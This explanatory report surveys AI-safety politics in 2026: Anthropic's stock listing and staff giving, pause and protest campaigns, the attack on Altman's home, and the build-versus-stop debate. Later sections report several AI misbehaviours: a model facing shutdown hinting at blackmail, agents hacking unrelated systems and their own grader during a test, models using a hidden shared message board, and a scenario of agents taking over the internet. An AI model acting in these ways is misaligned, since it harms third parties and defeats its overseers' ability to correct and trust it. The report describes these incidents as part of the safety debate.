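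The main evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founding is a 2023 post in which Altman said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start it. The post teased Yudkowsky for having sped up the technology he feared, so Altman had a reason to exaggerate. The Standard traces OpenAI to Elon Musk's fear of AI. Musk had publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which develops many of the arguments Yudkowsky had made online. In a May 2015 email to Musk that came out in a later lawsuit, Altman wrote that AI would almost certainly be built and that someone other than Google should build it first. This is good evidence of worry about superintelligence, but only indirect evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

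Anthropic has the best-documented ties of the three, but they are mostly through effective altruists and funders. Its closest link to Yudkowsky himself is Tallinn, a reader of his essays.

### The stock-market listing

Before a company goes public, its employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. A charity that receives such shares can't pay salaries with them. After the company goes public, the shares have a public price and a steady supply of buyers, so an employee, or the donor-advised fund that receives her shares, can sell them for cash.

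Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that staff and others have yet to receive. At the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

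*Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 within four trading days and reached a low of $73.85. On 4 December they last traded at $126, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

Most shareholders cannot sell yet because of a lock-up, a ban on selling after a listing. It lasts up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, although Anthropic's first-quarter results could end it sooner. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of their shares. MarketBeat expects one release of shares on 15 December, but KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

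### Pledges, matches and a company fund

If an engineer who joined Anthropic early pledges shares worth $1 million to charity, Anthropic adds $3 million of its own stock. The $4 million can go into a donor-advised fund, from which she later recommends grants. Anthropic would add only $1 million for a newer employee who made the same pledge.

About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share. If those figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to people who qualify for the higher match.

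Other shareholders bear part of the cost, because the reserved shares come to about 3% of the company and everyone else will own slightly less of it. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense linked to the giving.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At $126 a share they are worth about $107 billion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. The board may, but doesn't have to, add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the valuation rises by half. TechCrunch put the first of these rises at about $124.50 a share, which the price passed on 4 December. At the end of November, Anthropic had not yet published the detailed rules or a timetable for paying the money out.

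The seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal stakes. Forbes put each founder's fortune at roughly $20 billion at the listing price, and 80% of the total is about $112 billion. Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

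The founders would keep control even after giving the shares away. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them could outvote all the other shareholders on those matters.

The published totals depend heavily on what they include. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion covers the company fund, staff pledges and matches at $95 a share, but leaves out the founders. D'Ancona estimates $390 billion at the opening price of $111.50. Adding the founders to TechCrunch's estimate and using the higher price brings it to about $333 billion. The remaining $57 billion gap probably comes from d'Ancona's assumption that staff will give away half their equity.

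### What has reached charities

Anthropic has announced much smaller sums that it intends to spend sooner:

| Purpose | Amount | Reported position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Studying and addressing AI's effects on work | $200M | Committed |
| Claude Corps, which places coaches in charities to help them use AI | $150M | Pledged in June |
| Bay Area charities | $50M | Pledged through 2027; first $500,000 given |
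| Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40M | Given, but as political advocacy |

The three charitable commitments add up to $400 million, about 0.25 per cent of TechCrunch's total. Canelakes traces only the first $500,000 to working charities. That money went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and others in need, and a firefighters' toy programme. None of the three commitments is meant for research on controlling AI.

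The table leaves out gifts that employees have made on their own. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the companies that provide Anthropic staff with donor-advised funds, told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now" but didn't say how much. Charities may wait years to receive the value of shares that staff have put into these funds.

The paper total also changes even when nobody donates. TechCrunch's estimate would have been $144 billion on 23 November and about $207 billion on 4 December.

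### From a valuation to a yearly flow

A charity planning its budget needs to know how much might arrive each year. For AI-safety groups hoping for money from Anthropic's staff, a rough estimate is

yearly flow = V × s × k × p × a.

V is Anthropic's valuation, and s is the fraction of the company that staff have pledged or that Anthropic will add as a match. The $23 billion of pledges that TechCrunch reported equals about 242 million shares at $95 each. Adding the 550 million shares reserved for matches gives 792 million, worth about $66 billion at $83 each, or 4.4% of a $1.5 trillion valuation.

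The other three numbers are guesses. Suppose staff keep 75% of their pledges (k), donor-advised funds pay out 10% of the money in a year (p), and 20% of that goes to AI safety (a). Then

$1,500 billion × 4.4% × 75% × 10% × 20% = $0.99 billion.

That is more than half of the $1.8 billion that the funder bulletin expected the whole field to receive in 2026. The founders' $112 billion would add another $1.7 billion a year on the same assumptions. But fairly modest changes to the guesses produce very different answers:

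| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Share pledged or matched | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Pledges kept | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Paid out in a year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share for AI safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Yearly flow | $83 million | $990 million | $8.1 billion |

The high case is almost a hundred times the low one. It uses roughly the company's 4 December valuation and assumes that selling so many shares wouldn't lower their price.

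The share for AI safety is especially hard to guess. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI-safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, but those groups also include global health and animal welfare charities. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals. He told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that knowing the advisers who plan their giving might matter more.

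Even the middle case would be difficult to spend well. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, warned in the same report that getting large sums to good projects "is not an automatic step". *(The field would also need many more people to run and check them.)*

### Critics who may need the money

Many of the groups that could receive this money test Anthropic's models, judge its promises or advise governments on how to regulate it. When Lightcone appealed for donations in 2025, one reader asked whether a few rich Anthropic employees might soon cover most of its costs.

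A research charity might have a budget of $4 million, with $1.5 million of it coming from three Anthropic engineers. If its staff found that one of Anthropic's safety tests missed an obvious danger, the director could decide to soften the summary, or to look for the same fault at OpenAI first, without thinking of it as protecting a donor. This could happen even if the engineers had never asked for favours and might welcome the finding. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect, because they would be looking for reports that had never been written.

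Laws that slowed Anthropic down would probably lower its share price, and on TechCrunch's figures every $10 off the price removes about $16 billion from future giving. A charity that persuaded governments to halt advanced AI might therefore lose much of its own expected income. Anthropic seems aware of a similar pressure on its staff. According to Fortune (2026), it reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. One candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such wealth makes it harder to keep people committed to the mission.

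The donors' opinions may also shape the field without any pressure on the groups they fund. People who work at Anthropic mostly think building advanced AI can be justified. They are more likely to pay for research that makes models safer than for campaigns to shut their employer down, so the research groups could grow much faster than the campaigns.

Moskovitz and Tuna's decision to move their stake to a nonprofit, which they have not named, is one safeguard. They won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but the nonprofit will. Selling donated shares as soon as the lock-up ends would go further, because the value of the gift would no longer depend on Anthropic's success.

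Charities can also publish how much they receive from each AI company's staff, keep those donors out of decisions about research, or take the money through a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. A pooled fund makes it harder for a donor to punish a particular charity, but its managers still have to keep the donors happy. METR already declines payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models.

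A limit on dependence would be the most direct protection, but it could mean giving up a lot of money. Suppose every group agreed to take no more than 20% of its income from Anthropic's staff. If the field had $1.8 billion a year from other sources, it could accept at most $450 million a year from the staff, less than half of the flow in the middle case. Groups would have to turn down the rest or find other donors first. Refusing it might leave good safety research undone while the companies continued to spend far more on making their models capable.

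Anthropic's staff can reply that they choose the recipients themselves and that the company has no say. Many took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and some know better than an outside grantmaker which research is useful. When Anthropic announced Claude Corps, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quoted the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The objection applies more strongly to a programme the company runs than to an engineer's private gift to its critics.

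Staff can also point out that they cannot take back shares they have put into a donor-advised fund. This protects charities in general if an employee changes her mind about giving, but it doesn't protect any particular charity, because she still recommends where the grants go and can choose a different one each year.

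## Pause and protest groups

Most of the groups that campaign to shut down companies like Anthropic have received little money from the large safety funders, and Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund them. MIRI also wants to halt the building of advanced AI, and many protesters have read its leaders' book, but these groups rely more than MIRI does on volunteers, marches and sponsored videos.

### Five campaigns

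The first groups started in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a public subject and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had been active in effective altruism, founded its American branch, which became a separate organisation. Polls showed that most Americans liked the idea of a pause, and Elmore was surprised that so few people in AI safety wanted to talk to the public.

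| Group | Started | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Netherlands, 2023 | A worldwide pause in training the most powerful models | Volunteer chapters, lawful protest, contacting politicians |
| PauseAI US | San Francisco, 2023 | A treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to continue | Protest at first, now mostly lobbying |
| Stop AI | Bay Area, 2024 | A permanent ban on AI smarter than people | Civil disobedience |
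| ControlAI | London, 2023 | A ban on superintelligence | Meetings with legislators, paid video |
| Stop the AI Race | San Francisco, first march in March 2026 | A promise from each company to pause if all the others do | Lawful marches |

Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and let police arrest them. They hoped to argue in court that they broke the law to prevent a much greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a San Francisco stage to hand Sam Altman a subpoena for their trial.

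PauseAI US has shifted its focus from protests to helping voters talk to their representatives. Elmore says in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that she had expected to spend most of her time protesting against the industry. She thinks the early protests were useful, though small, because people had reasonably asked why nobody was in the street if AI was so dangerous. Now that other groups hold protests, she has moved to Washington. Elliot Callender, from the San Francisco picnic, is also planning actions at the Capitol after his month outside OpenAI, according to Marketplace.

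ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded, pays popular video makers to cover the dangers of AI. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. SciShow's Hank Green took the sponsorship although he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Many viewers can presumably watch the episode and, like Green, remain unpersuaded.

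### Why the large funders stayed away

PauseAI and PauseAI US have depended mainly on individual supporters. For about a decade, the wealthy donors behind AI safety instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions and training people to work in them.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the movement avoided publicity partly for fear that public warnings would convince people that superintelligence was possible and start a race to build it. That had arguably happened already, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI. Elmore remembers that when she asked why nobody talked to the public, people told her that the subject was too strange and that "it looks bad for the community if you look weird".

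Coefficient Giving declined to comment for the Inquirer's report. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues against popular campaigning for reasons a cautious funder could share. He thinks AI safety's main advantages are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass movement could lose both. The demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, may also have little to do with extinction, so a movement that adopts them could win those laws and forget its original purpose.

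Campaigners reply that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever has organised. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that if the AI-safety community stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a fellowship for video makers, complains that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Protest groups struggle to offer such proof because no earlier campaign has stopped a technology like this one, whereas grantmakers can judge researchers by their earlier papers.

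Polling by the Seismic Foundation gives some support to Leicht's worry about extinction getting lost, since the public ranked extinction last among possible concerns about AI. But the result also supports McCoy's position, because a cause with so little public priority probably needs allies.

In 2026 more money went into public persuasion, but much of it went to people who make videos or write books, and groups that organise marches gained much less. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, which over a year is about 0.1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has reportedly tried to limit its spending on advocacy.

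### From Anthropic's door to OpenAI's

On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's San Francisco office to those of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office the year before. Holly Elmore and MIRI's Nate Soares spoke at the march.

Trazzi called the march the biggest AI-safety protest in US history and put the turnout at nearly 200, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Transformer's reporter estimated between "a few dozen" and "a couple hundred" and thought everyone could have fitted into about two train carriages. Trazzi's number is at the top of that range, so the accounts differ mainly in tone. The marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, and their signs included one with the wish that the companies' chips would "chip and shatter". Some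 coverage used an AI-generated picture of a dense crowd behind a banner about saving jobs.

The group asked each chief executive to promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same, a narrower demand than its name suggests. Because no company would have to stop alone, the promise removes the usual excuse for continuing. When a Bloomberg journalist asked DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in January about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so." None of the companies had directly responded to the marchers by July.

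The next march, on Saturday 11 July, began at OpenAI and continued to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates again varied. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, saw hundreds of people, Financial Express gave about 400, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Even the lowest count, over 200, is slightly above Trazzi's for March. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher and MATS fellow, told the Chronicle she doubted that demonstrations would be enough by themselves but hoped they would get people to contact their representatives.

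On 17 September the marchers started at OpenAI again, passed Anthropic's office beside the Dreamforce technology conference and finished at City Hall. They wanted the city to declare an AI state of emergency and urged employees to leave both companies. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) describes dozens of protesters, while *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) puts the number that morning at about two dozen. About two dozen people also gathered outside OpenAI on 20 October.

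The drop in turnout may not mean that support collapsed just as AI risk became front-page news, because the two big marches were on Saturdays and the small protests were on a Thursday and a Tuesday, when most people have work or classes. The October rally was also one of many that day. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports walkouts in 50 cities and on college campuses, organised by Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had launched in August. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the October rally, but the signs were about water, data centres and the power of big technology companies. If the movement continues in this direction, it will be larger than Trazzi's marches and less focused on superintelligence, much as Leicht feared.

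### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a bottle with a burning rag at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. The fire went out by itself. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was threatening to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested two other people over a gunshot near the house that weekend, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

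Moreno-Gama was carrying kerosene and a document with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026). The document's first part, "Your Last Warning", advocated killing them. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a line from the court filings in which the writer says he "must lead by example".

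He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI banned him after the attack and said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

The Texas man accused of attacking Sam Altman faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (SF District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). Federal prosecutors also charged him with attempting to destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered destructive device. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, accuses prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to please a billionaire (Bloomberg Government,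 *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). The judge accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in jail because of the danger to the public (Courthouse News).

In June police were looking for a young woman who had asked his hotel for a late checkout on his behalf and whom they suspected of helping him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). As of 8 July he was awaiting trial, and a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. His diagnosis would allow him to ask for treatment instead of prosecution, but she was not asking for that yet.

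### Whether warnings lead to violence

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on "doomer" rhetoric. Altman wrote that night that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He also mentioned an "incendiary article" about himself, which Hindustan Times' *Who is Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama?* takes to be a *New Yorker* piece on whether people could trust him. If so, he was objecting to criticism of his character as much as to warnings of extinction.

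The warnings could contribute to violence because someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone may decide that killing an executive is the lesser evil. The document police found contained the phrase "our impending extinction", and a blog in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

But that reasoning holds only if violence would also reduce the danger, and the movement's leaders say it wouldn't. If one company lost its chief executive, it would appoint another, and its competitors would carry on in the meantime. Only governments can stop all of them, and governments are less likely to act for a movement that voters associate with firebombs. PauseAI also objects on moral grounds, calling violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for".

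Critics point out that Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement. He was describing states enforcing a treaty, not a private person attacking a house. Most readers can follow that distinction, but someone having a psychotic episode may not.

Nearly everyone who worries about AI is peaceful, as campaigners often point out, but this doesn't rule out warnings causing a few attacks. Jacob Coxon's warning had over 100 million views. If a message like that reached 100 million people and drove one in 50 million of them to violence, there would be two attacks, and no survey could detect a difference between its readers and other people. Nor can we conclude that the warnings caused an attack because one man, who may have been psychotic, carried one out.

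Transformer compares AI safety with the climate movement, which has warned of catastrophe for decades without much violence against oil executives. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but millions of people contribute to climate change, while few enough people run the leading AI companies that a protester could list them. Opposition to abortion may be a closer comparison. Most people who call abortion murder have never hurt anyone, but a few have killed doctors they held personally responsible.

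In November 2025 Stop AI alleged that one of its founders had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that the founder had renounced nonviolence. No court had ruled on the allegation at the time. The group warned the police and the AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The episode shows that a nonviolent group can attract someone its own members find frightening, but also that those members may be the first to report him. PauseAI's members had much less chance of noticing anything about Moreno-Gama, because he sent only 34 messages in two years.

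John Sherman, a campaigner whom the Center for AI Safety had hired to reach the public, told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The centre parted with him after little more than two weeks, and he said he regretted the language. His remark recommended a crime, whereas the claim that AI may kill everyone is a prediction that could be true. A rule against making that prediction would also have applied to Altman, who signed a public statement in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction.

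Stopping the warnings would also leave much of the anger. Many of the Reddit and Instagram users who cheered the attack had no obvious connection to AI safety, and Transformer compared them with the fans of the man accused of killing a health-insurance executive in 2024. Transformer argues that lawful campaigns give such people something better to do. It offers no direct evidence that the campaigns have prevented an attack, though closing them seems unlikely to make anyone safer.

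### Holly Elmore and the safety researchers

Elmore is harsher about her former friends than about most politicians. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira. She called Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company and called Zvi Mowshowitz's work "the definition of regulatory capture", where people who should restrain an industry end up serving it.

She thinks some people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company will win and bring about a wonderful future on terms nobody else has agreed to, which she compares to a coup against everyone on Earth. Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, objected to her habit of psychoanalysing people. Her argument about motive is the weakest part of her case, because an engineer with shares could hold the same opinions for honest reasons.

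Her complaint about access is easier to check. She says technical safety researchers now either work for AI companies or depend on them for permission to study their models. This is a little overstated, because researchers can study models that anyone can download. But METR does rely on the companies for free access to their most advanced systems so that it can evaluate them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has said that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, also sees a real risk that AI-safety people are "too cozy" with the companies.

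When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he acknowledged that neither the company nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He went because he thought he could do more good by helping to shape Claude's character. Elmore replies that making an AI well behaved doesn't settle who controls it, and that anyone who sees the danger should want to stop development first and decide later whether to restart. Carlsmith could agree that the world should stop and still think that, until it does, someone careful should have his job.

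Campaigners also benefit from research inside the companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted that it might blackmail someone to prevent it. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and then it drew 10 million views. Spartz relied on Anthropic's safety researchers to run the experiment and on the company to publish it, which it could have chosen not to do.

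## Build or stop: the arguments on each side

Elmore's quarrel with Carlsmith is part of a much wider split. In the LessWrong post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, tried to describe that split by dividing people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will build it regardless, so their own company or country had better get there first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

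People in both camps signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction. Tegmark's institute wrote a second statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. Someone at one of those companies told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career.

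Many who replied didn't fit either camp. One pointed out that "never build it" and "don't build it until it's safe" are different positions, though others answered that both call for the same action now. Another proposed a third group, people so unsure which approach will work that they want to fund both. A reader who works at OpenAI supported regulation but thought the word "superintelligence" too vague to base a law on. Another liked the safety condition but not the requirement for public support, because people had also opposed seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine.

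Nobody seems to have polled a representative sample of safety researchers on which side they take. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would lose most of its value because AI systems didn't do what their makers intended. Only 44 replied, and their median answer was 30%. Someone who gives that answer could be on either side, since a person may join an AI company because they think the danger is high.

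Tegmark also thought Camp A preferred voluntary promises and Camp B preferred binding law. That has become less true. Dario Amodei, as clear a member of Camp A as anyone, now wants Congress to regulate Anthropic.

### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Their argument has five steps:

1. If development continues, some company will eventually build an AI much more capable than people.
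2. Nobody chooses such a system's goals directly. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, without knowing what it has come to want. Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, an interview with Soares, summarises this as AI being "grown not crafted".
3. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from switching it off.
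4. Its good behaviour while weak doesn't show what it will do once it can overpower everyone. People would learn the answer only when it was too late to try again.
5. One such system anywhere is enough, so the ban has to cover everyone.

MIRI calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments don't step in, and its research leaders put the chance at upwards of 90%.

Critics mostly attack the fourth step. One of Tegmark's readers, who leans towards Camp A, found it deeply implausible that people could learn nothing useful from systems just short of superintelligence. If each generation of AI is slightly more capable than the last, engineers may get many chances to find mistakes before one is fatal. Soares replies that intelligence has thresholds, so a small improvement may let a system do something no earlier system could.

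Others accept that the danger is real but think the argument does harm. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a response, apparently by William MacAskill, that puts the risk at 1–10%. He fears that people told that only a decades-long ban can save them will decide one is impossible and give up. They might also neglect easier ways to reduce the risk, or support putting all AI development under one authority, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

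### The case for building

Amodei gives his reasons in two essays, published in September and November 2026. In the second, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he went into AI hoping to speed up medical research, and soon came to ask whether anyone should work on it at all. His answer can also be set out in five steps:

1. AI could cure most major diseases and make people much richer, so not building it has a cost. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.
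2. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI. If the careful ones leave, the others will continue, and some of them are dictatorships.
3. The risk isn't fixed. It depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems.
4. A careful company at the frontier can get its competitors to be more careful, by publishing its methods, attracting the best staff and arguing for good laws.
5. Careful people should therefore build AI, slow down when the risk requires it, and stop if they ever conclude that it can't be made safe.

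He calls the fourth step a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei acknowledges that pulling rivals towards better safety works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this admission seriously weakens the case for the strategy. He argues that the leading company also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence, and that the safety gains don't justify this if even the best safety practices are far from adequate.

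The size of the risk doesn't settle the matter by itself. Suppose a careful developer can cut the risk of catastrophe, p, by a tenth, while a campaign has a 15% chance of halting development and removing the risk altogether. On those numbers the campaign is better whether p is 90% or 5%. But a halt also means giving up the benefits. If these are worth accepting a 2% risk of catastrophe, the two choices are worth

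developer: 0.10 × p
campaign: 0.15 × (p − 2%).

If the risk is 90%, as MIRI estimates, the developer lowers it by 9 percentage points and the campaign by 13.2. If it is 5%, in the middle of MacAskill's range, the developer lowers it by 0.5 points and the campaign by 0.45. These reductions are hypothetical, and they leave out any harm the developer does by speeding up the race. But they show how two people could agree about what developers and campaigners can each achieve and still choose differently because they estimate the risk differently.

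### Positions in between

Much of the argument in 2026 has been among people who want AI to slow down but disagree about how much. They differ mainly over whether to stop now and what would justify continuing:

| Who | Stop now? | When to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Yes | Never |
| MIRI | Yes, everywhere | Once people know how to do it safely |
| Eli Lifland | Yes, starting in the United States | Slowly, under a deal with China or, if talks fail, just fast enough to stay ahead of it |
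| Stop the AI Race | Only if every major lab does | Not part of its demand |
| Amodei | No, but go more slowly | As safety work catches up |

Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He does not fit well into Tegmark's division, because he would stop racing today but might start again.

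The largest group asking for a middle course works at AI companies. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, staff at several of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that now has 1,386 signatories. They include OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories warn that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance too quickly for anyone to control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down.

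It does not ask anybody to slow down yet. This probably made it easier to sign, since people who want a pause next month and people who want one available for emergencies could both support it. One signatory added that a pause would work only if it were international, and that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

### How hard alignment is

In January, before he called for a slower pace, Amodei said in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he deeply believed humanity would get through the arrival of powerful AI. He also argued that the classic case for doom has a hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, while real models have a mix of human-like motives and personalities. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader answered that this was "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than a hidden assumption. The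 reader argued that a model may seem easygoing now because it isn't yet good enough at achieving its goals.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. They broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

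The incident helped change Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

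He still thought alignment could be solved. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for one, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can now study the problem. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

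To someone on the stop side, the attack shows that companies can't control even systems too weak to do lasting damage, while Amodei sees it as a warning that came early enough to learn from. Some of the companies' own experts are less confident than he is. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, but he wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one, according to NDTV. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Lifland thinks alignment work needs many years, not one or two.

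Amodei's case would look stronger, and the stop side's second step weaker, if researchers could forecast how a new model would misbehave before training it and were repeatedly right in tests that outsiders designed. If each generation instead found new ways to cheat despite fixes to the last one, or got better at hiding it, his optimism would be hard to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that success with weak systems proves little about strong ones. They may be right, but that argument makes their fourth step very hard to test without running the risk they want to avoid.

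### Whether abstaining slows anyone

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in a new version, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

People who favour building could call this realistic, since a pause by one company might let a less careful one take the lead. Their opponents had always said that competition would weaken such promises, and Anthropic dropped this one before it had ever led to a long pause in training. The change also makes it harder to rely on Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it decided AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out, or why he would then stop.

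The companies have since held back some work anyway:

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
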